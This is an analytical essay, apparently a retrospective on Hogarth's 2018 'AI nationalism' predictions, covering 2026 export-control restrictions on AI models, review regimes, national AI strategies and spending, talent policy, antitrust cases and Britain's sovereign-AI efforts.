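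It is much less clear that the motive was nationalist. A government worried about hackers would want the safeguards fixed whatever the hackers' nationality. The Economist suspected that targeting foreigners was only a way to get them fixed, and export law makes this plausible. Export controls cover transfers to foreigners, and American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a ban on foreign users was the obvious tool if the Commerce Department wanted to stop a model quickly. And if Anthropic's tests were right, barring foreigners from Fable did little to protect an American lead, because a Chinese model could already do what had caused the alarm.

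The directive probably began as a security measure, and officials then handled it in a way that favoured Americans. American organisations got Mythos back first. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, a parallel Hogarth had drawn in 2018. Foreign users lost access whatever the reason. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

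### Voluntary review or licensing

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order that appeared to rule out this kind of control. Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

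Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and requires the companies to store a model in a high-security environment during the review. Fortune (2026) reported that companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework.

Several critics think "voluntary" is the wrong word. One commentator had predicted that the order would create an involuntary approval system, and he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. In October, with the framework still unpublished, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. The legal journal Just Security stressed the limits of the order, arguing that compulsory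 licensing would need authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without that authority.

Both views can be right. The executive order doesn't compel anyone, but the government showed in June that it could use export controls to withdraw a model after release. A company that refuses a review now has to consider that risk. The arrangement therefore works much like licensing for developers of closed models, except that the rules aren't public.

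Licensing alone would not make the framework AI nationalism, since governments license medicines and aircraft for everyone's safety. It would be stronger evidence of AI nationalism if the framework favoured American users or kept models from other countries. According to Conner, it is an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What laboratories stopped publishing

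Hogarth predicted that some key research would disappear from public view so that malicious actors could not use it. The trend was visible by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, so this only partly fits his forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to selected organisations because it could find software vulnerabilities. That motive matches Hogarth's prediction, but Anthropic was restricting the use of a product more than withholding research.

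Chinese companies are the main exception. Several, including Moonshot, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. The American framework excludes open models, perhaps because no government can recall a file that people around the world have already copied. Secrecy at two or three American laboratories delays the spread of dangerous knowledge, but probably not for long if others reach the same results and publish them.

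### State ownership

Hogarth expected more activity at the bottom of his list, but so far this has not happened with nationalisation, the last item. As of December 2026, no state had taken over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any comparable company.

Governments have bought minority stakes instead. In August 2025 the United States took just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The purchase fits direct investment in key companies, which is in the middle of Hogarth's list, but Intel makes chips rather than leading AI models.

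China's version is cheaper and gives the state more say. In 2018 Hogarth mentioned talk of Beijing taking 1% "special management shares" in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Because such a small stake can secure a board seat, the state has little reason to buy these companies outright.

The US government has also put pressure on companies it does not own. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after contract talks broke down. Anthropic had refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. Hogarth took Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Pentagon contract as a sign that companies and governments would come into conflict. He expected governments to respond by drawing their best AI companies closer, as customers, investors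 or eventually owners, but after the dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon looked for other suppliers.

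## Did a race follow, and could smaller countries keep up?

Governments did start competing over AI after 2018, at least in their announcements. Hogarth had expected a surge of state money, but outside China, companies paid for nearly all the growth that followed. He also thought a rich but smaller country could still afford the computers to compete with America and China, but doing so has become much harder.

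### How far AI rose up the agenda

The *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 30 countries and regions that had followed Canada in publishing a national AI strategy by December 2020. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), based on a search of 205 states, puts the number at 49 by then and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. Newer plans give more weight to computing power and to national control of data. Strategies are easy to publish, though, so the count is better evidence of what governments intend than of what they have done.

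America had no coordinated AI strategy in 2018. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", and that November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which puts the Energy Department in charge of using AI to speed up science. The administration compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. The department's first awards totaled $320 million, about 1% of what Hogarth said the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. China still has its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it added an "AI Plus" plan to use AI everywhere, much like the railways in Ding and Dafoe's account. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

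Hogarth predicted that AI would become the single most important area of policy, and it hasn't. In March 2026 Britain's then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, named it as one of three big opportunities for growth, alongside closer ties with Europe and regional renewal, according to Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*. Her successor, John Healey, told MPs in October that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*. His AI package was just over £700 million, well under 0.1% of what the British state spends in a year. DSIT, the science department that had led on AI, closed in 2026, and its work went to two other departments and the Cabinet Office. The closure could mean that AI had become a concern for every department, or that it no longer needed one of its own.

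Politicians in Washington also pay far more attention to AI than they used to. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Voters were slower to take an interest. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, they mostly named the government, the economy and immigration, and hardly anyone mentioned AI.

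### Who paid

The essay's baseline was the $20–30 billion that the largest technology companies spent on AI in 2016. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. That is 13 to 20 times the baseline. The comparison is rough, because capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out researchers' salaries, but investment has probably reached the lower part of Hogarth's range of 10 to 100 times the 2018 level.

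He had made that range conditional on governments acting as they did in the Manhattan Project, and the American government didn't. Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put 14 times that amount, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025 alone. The federal total leaves out tax breaks, work done inside government, and most of the $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories that Congress approved in 2022. The private figure would still be several times larger under a generous count that included those subsidies.

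China fits Hogarth's prediction better, because the state became the main investor in AI there. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year ($84–98 billion), with the government providing about 400 billion yuan of it. Of the two leading countries, though, China was spending less than the United States.

### Competing for researchers

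Several governments have tried to attract researchers since 2018, though not only the 700 or so who Hogarth thought could advance AI. In October 2025 China began offering young foreign scientists and engineers a K visa, which doesn't require a job offer. Canada's 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. Britain has a £54 million Global Talent Fund, according to Lewis Silkin's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025), though the fund also covers sciences other than AI.

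America has gone the other way, despite having gained more from foreign researchers than any other country. Zhang and colleagues reported that in 2019, 64% of new AI PhDs in North America were international students, and about 82% of the foreign graduates stayed in the United States. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. By those figures, arrivals had already fallen by almost half before the final year, so the fee can't explain the whole decline.

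Companies bid much more than governments for the few people Hogarth had in mind. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, more than three times Britain's entire fund. A $100,000 visa fee matters little to an employer willing to pay that much, but it matters to a start-up hiring an ordinary engineer. American policy therefore does little to keep out the 700, and more to keep out the many competent engineers who, on Hogarth's other theory, would decide the race.

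Some states also try to stop people from leaving, as China did with the founders of Manus. Hogarth's list of state actions included nothing like this.

### Google and Amazon in court

Hogarth predicted that rivalry with China would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action. As support, he quoted notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing. The argument in the notes was that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

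The prediction held for 28 months, until the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. The first Trump administration brought the case while it was also trying to force TikTok out of Chinese hands, so its hostility to China did not stop it from acting against Google. The department sued Google again in January 2023 over advertising technology. That September, the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of keeping prices high and punishing sellers who charged less elsewhere. The judge set the Amazon trial for February 2027.

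In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and in April 2025 another judge ruled that it had illegally monopolized two advertising markets. In the second case the government asked the court to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

AI did soften the remedies in the search case. In late 2024 the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. By March 2025, under Trump, the department still wanted Chrome sold but had dropped the demand about AI stakes, saying that a ban might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. Google argued that the proposals would hold America back in a technology race with China, an argument Zuckerberg had made earlier.

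In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep Chrome, but he barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He gave AI as a main reason for not imposing stricter remedies, because chatbots had become serious competitors to Google and investors were putting large sums into them. Google and the government both appealed.

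So AI helped Google in court, but more because of competition from companies like OpenAI than because of fear of China. Hogarth deserves a little credit, since he wrote that the companies would be safe "for now" and the government did back down over Google's stakes in AI companies. But he had predicted no action, and the government brought three major cases.

### Whether rivalry made AI faster

AI has advanced very quickly since 2018, and governments now talk constantly about a race. In March 2026 the British government headlined an announcement *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. But companies had strong reasons to hurry regardless of any rivalry between states. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to respond because it feared for its search business. Showing that rivalry between states sped up progress would require evidence that companies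 would otherwise have spent less or taken longer.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) draw a causal diagram of how competition between states might drive AI development. In their model, a country that worries about a rival's AI power invests in chips, electricity and skilled workers, and the rival does the same or tries to sabotage it. This is close to Hogarth's feedback loop. But they present the model as hypotheses for later testing and describe early AI development as "heavily market-based".

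The most plausible effect of rivalry so far is on regulation. In January 2025 Trump withdrew earlier AI directives, citing American dominance, and that December he signed an order meant to limit state AI laws for the same reason. If those orders let companies build sooner, rivalry sped up AI a bit. But the Senate struck out a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, and state legislatures then passed a record number of AI bills.

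Governments have also slowed AI down in the name of national security. American chip controls were meant to hold back Chinese laboratories, and the June 2026 order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable to everyone for weeks. Nobody has a good estimate of whether state rivalry has sped AI up more than it has slowed it down. Better evidence that it speeds AI up would be a very large state project that achieved something companies had no commercial reason to attempt, and the Genesis Mission could eventually become such a project.

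### What Britain could afford

Hogarth's claim that smaller states could compete on compute rested on 2018 costs in the hundreds of millions. Eight years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion, according to The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). The £45 billion in Hogarth's thought experiment, roughly $60 billion, is well under two-thirds of what either company has raised. Britain could still find that much if it thought its survival depended on it, so the claim is not quite false, but a large research grant would no longer be enough.

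Britain's actual spending is much closer to the roughly £500 million it planned in 2018 than to the amount in the thought experiment. In 2025 the government allocated £2 billion for the four years from 2026, as reported in Highways Magazine's *Spending Review*. That is about £500 million a year, roughly what the 2018 plan would have spent over several years.

Other announcements are harder to add up. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, but this may include some of the same money. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reports up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. There are also the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and Healey's £700 million. Adding everything together, without subtracting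 overlaps, gives about £5.6 billion, or £1.4 billion a year, which is 3% of the £45 billion.

The Sovereign AI Fund is the closest Britain has come to Hogarth's AI patriotism. It opened in April 2026 and, according to TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund*, works like a venture capital fund inside government. It usually invests £1–10 million in a company and can also provide up to a million processor hours on a supercomputer. By comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million processor hours to train its V3 model in 2024, and Meta used about 31 million for its largest Llama model that year. So the fund can help a start-up build something specialised, but not a frontier model. Its £500 million is less than 1% of what OpenAI has raised.

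Such a policy is also hard to keep British. One of the fund's first investments was in Isomorphic Labs, a London drug discovery company that Alphabet set up in 2021. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information disclosures to report that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. In October HM Treasury (2026), in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, promised the fund another £60 million and said the wider package would cut dependence on other countries. The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so American companies may contribute more to that project than the British government does.

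Other countries have mostly put their money into computers. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. There are 85 in China, 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 in South Asia. Private companies still own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that only a handful of places, including Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan, had working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

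### What became of the companies Hogarth named

Amazon, Google and Tencent have not bought any of the five British companies that Hogarth called independent start-ups, though SoftBank bought Graphcore and Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace. BenevolentAI, which uses machine learning to look for drugs, listed on the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022 and lost most of its value. It left the exchange in 2025 by merging into a private company in Luxembourg. Prowler, a private company in Cambridge, changed its name to Secondmind in 2020 and moved into design software for carmakers. Ocado, the online grocer that sells warehouse robots, was not a start-up even in 2018, and has been listed on the London Stock Exchange since 2010.

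Blocking takeovers would have done little for most of these companies, which needed customers and better results. Graphcore struggled to sell chips against Nvidia, and BenevolentAI's drugs disappointed investors. Darktrace supports Hogarth's argument better because it was profitable when an American firm bought it. DeepMind is a stronger example still, but Britain had allowed its sale before he wrote the essay.

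### Whether to try to catch up

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote to the AI minister asking for a national AI sovereignty plan. The letter became public in October. The council warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology, as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming ‘high-value AI customer’*. It wanted ministers to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of investment decisions, and try out British models in hospitals and national security. It also suggested considering an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. A year earlier, *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), by the Cambridge group ai@cam, had similarly concluded that Britain's approach to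 sovereign AI could "not yet" deliver what ministers wanted.

The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up with America's best models would be "doomed". It argues that any effort that spent much less than OpenAI or Anthropic would lack credibility, and that governments are bad at risky research. Its example is Quaero, a rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005 and that few people now remember. It would prefer countries to build data centres, so that they could run open models if America cut them off. It also sees an advantage in being a big customer, because American companies that depend on foreign revenue will lobby their government to let them keep selling.

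The two disagree less than they seem to, because the council wanted Britain to keep its access to leading foreign systems and did not ask for a British rival to OpenAI. It asked ministers to decide where dependence was acceptable. A weaker model can also be worth having. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and it is well behind the frontier. But according to CNAS, the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it did so better than one of Meta's models.

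They do disagree about whether a good customer is safe. The June 2026 order is a warning, since foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's models however much they were paying. But it lasted less than three weeks and Americans lost access too, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a long dispute between allies. The council's worry seems reasonable to the extent that a country has no time to lobby against an order that takes effect the same evening. Having somewhere to run an open model would help under either plan, but the average wait to connect to the electricity grid is three years in Britain, compared with two in America.
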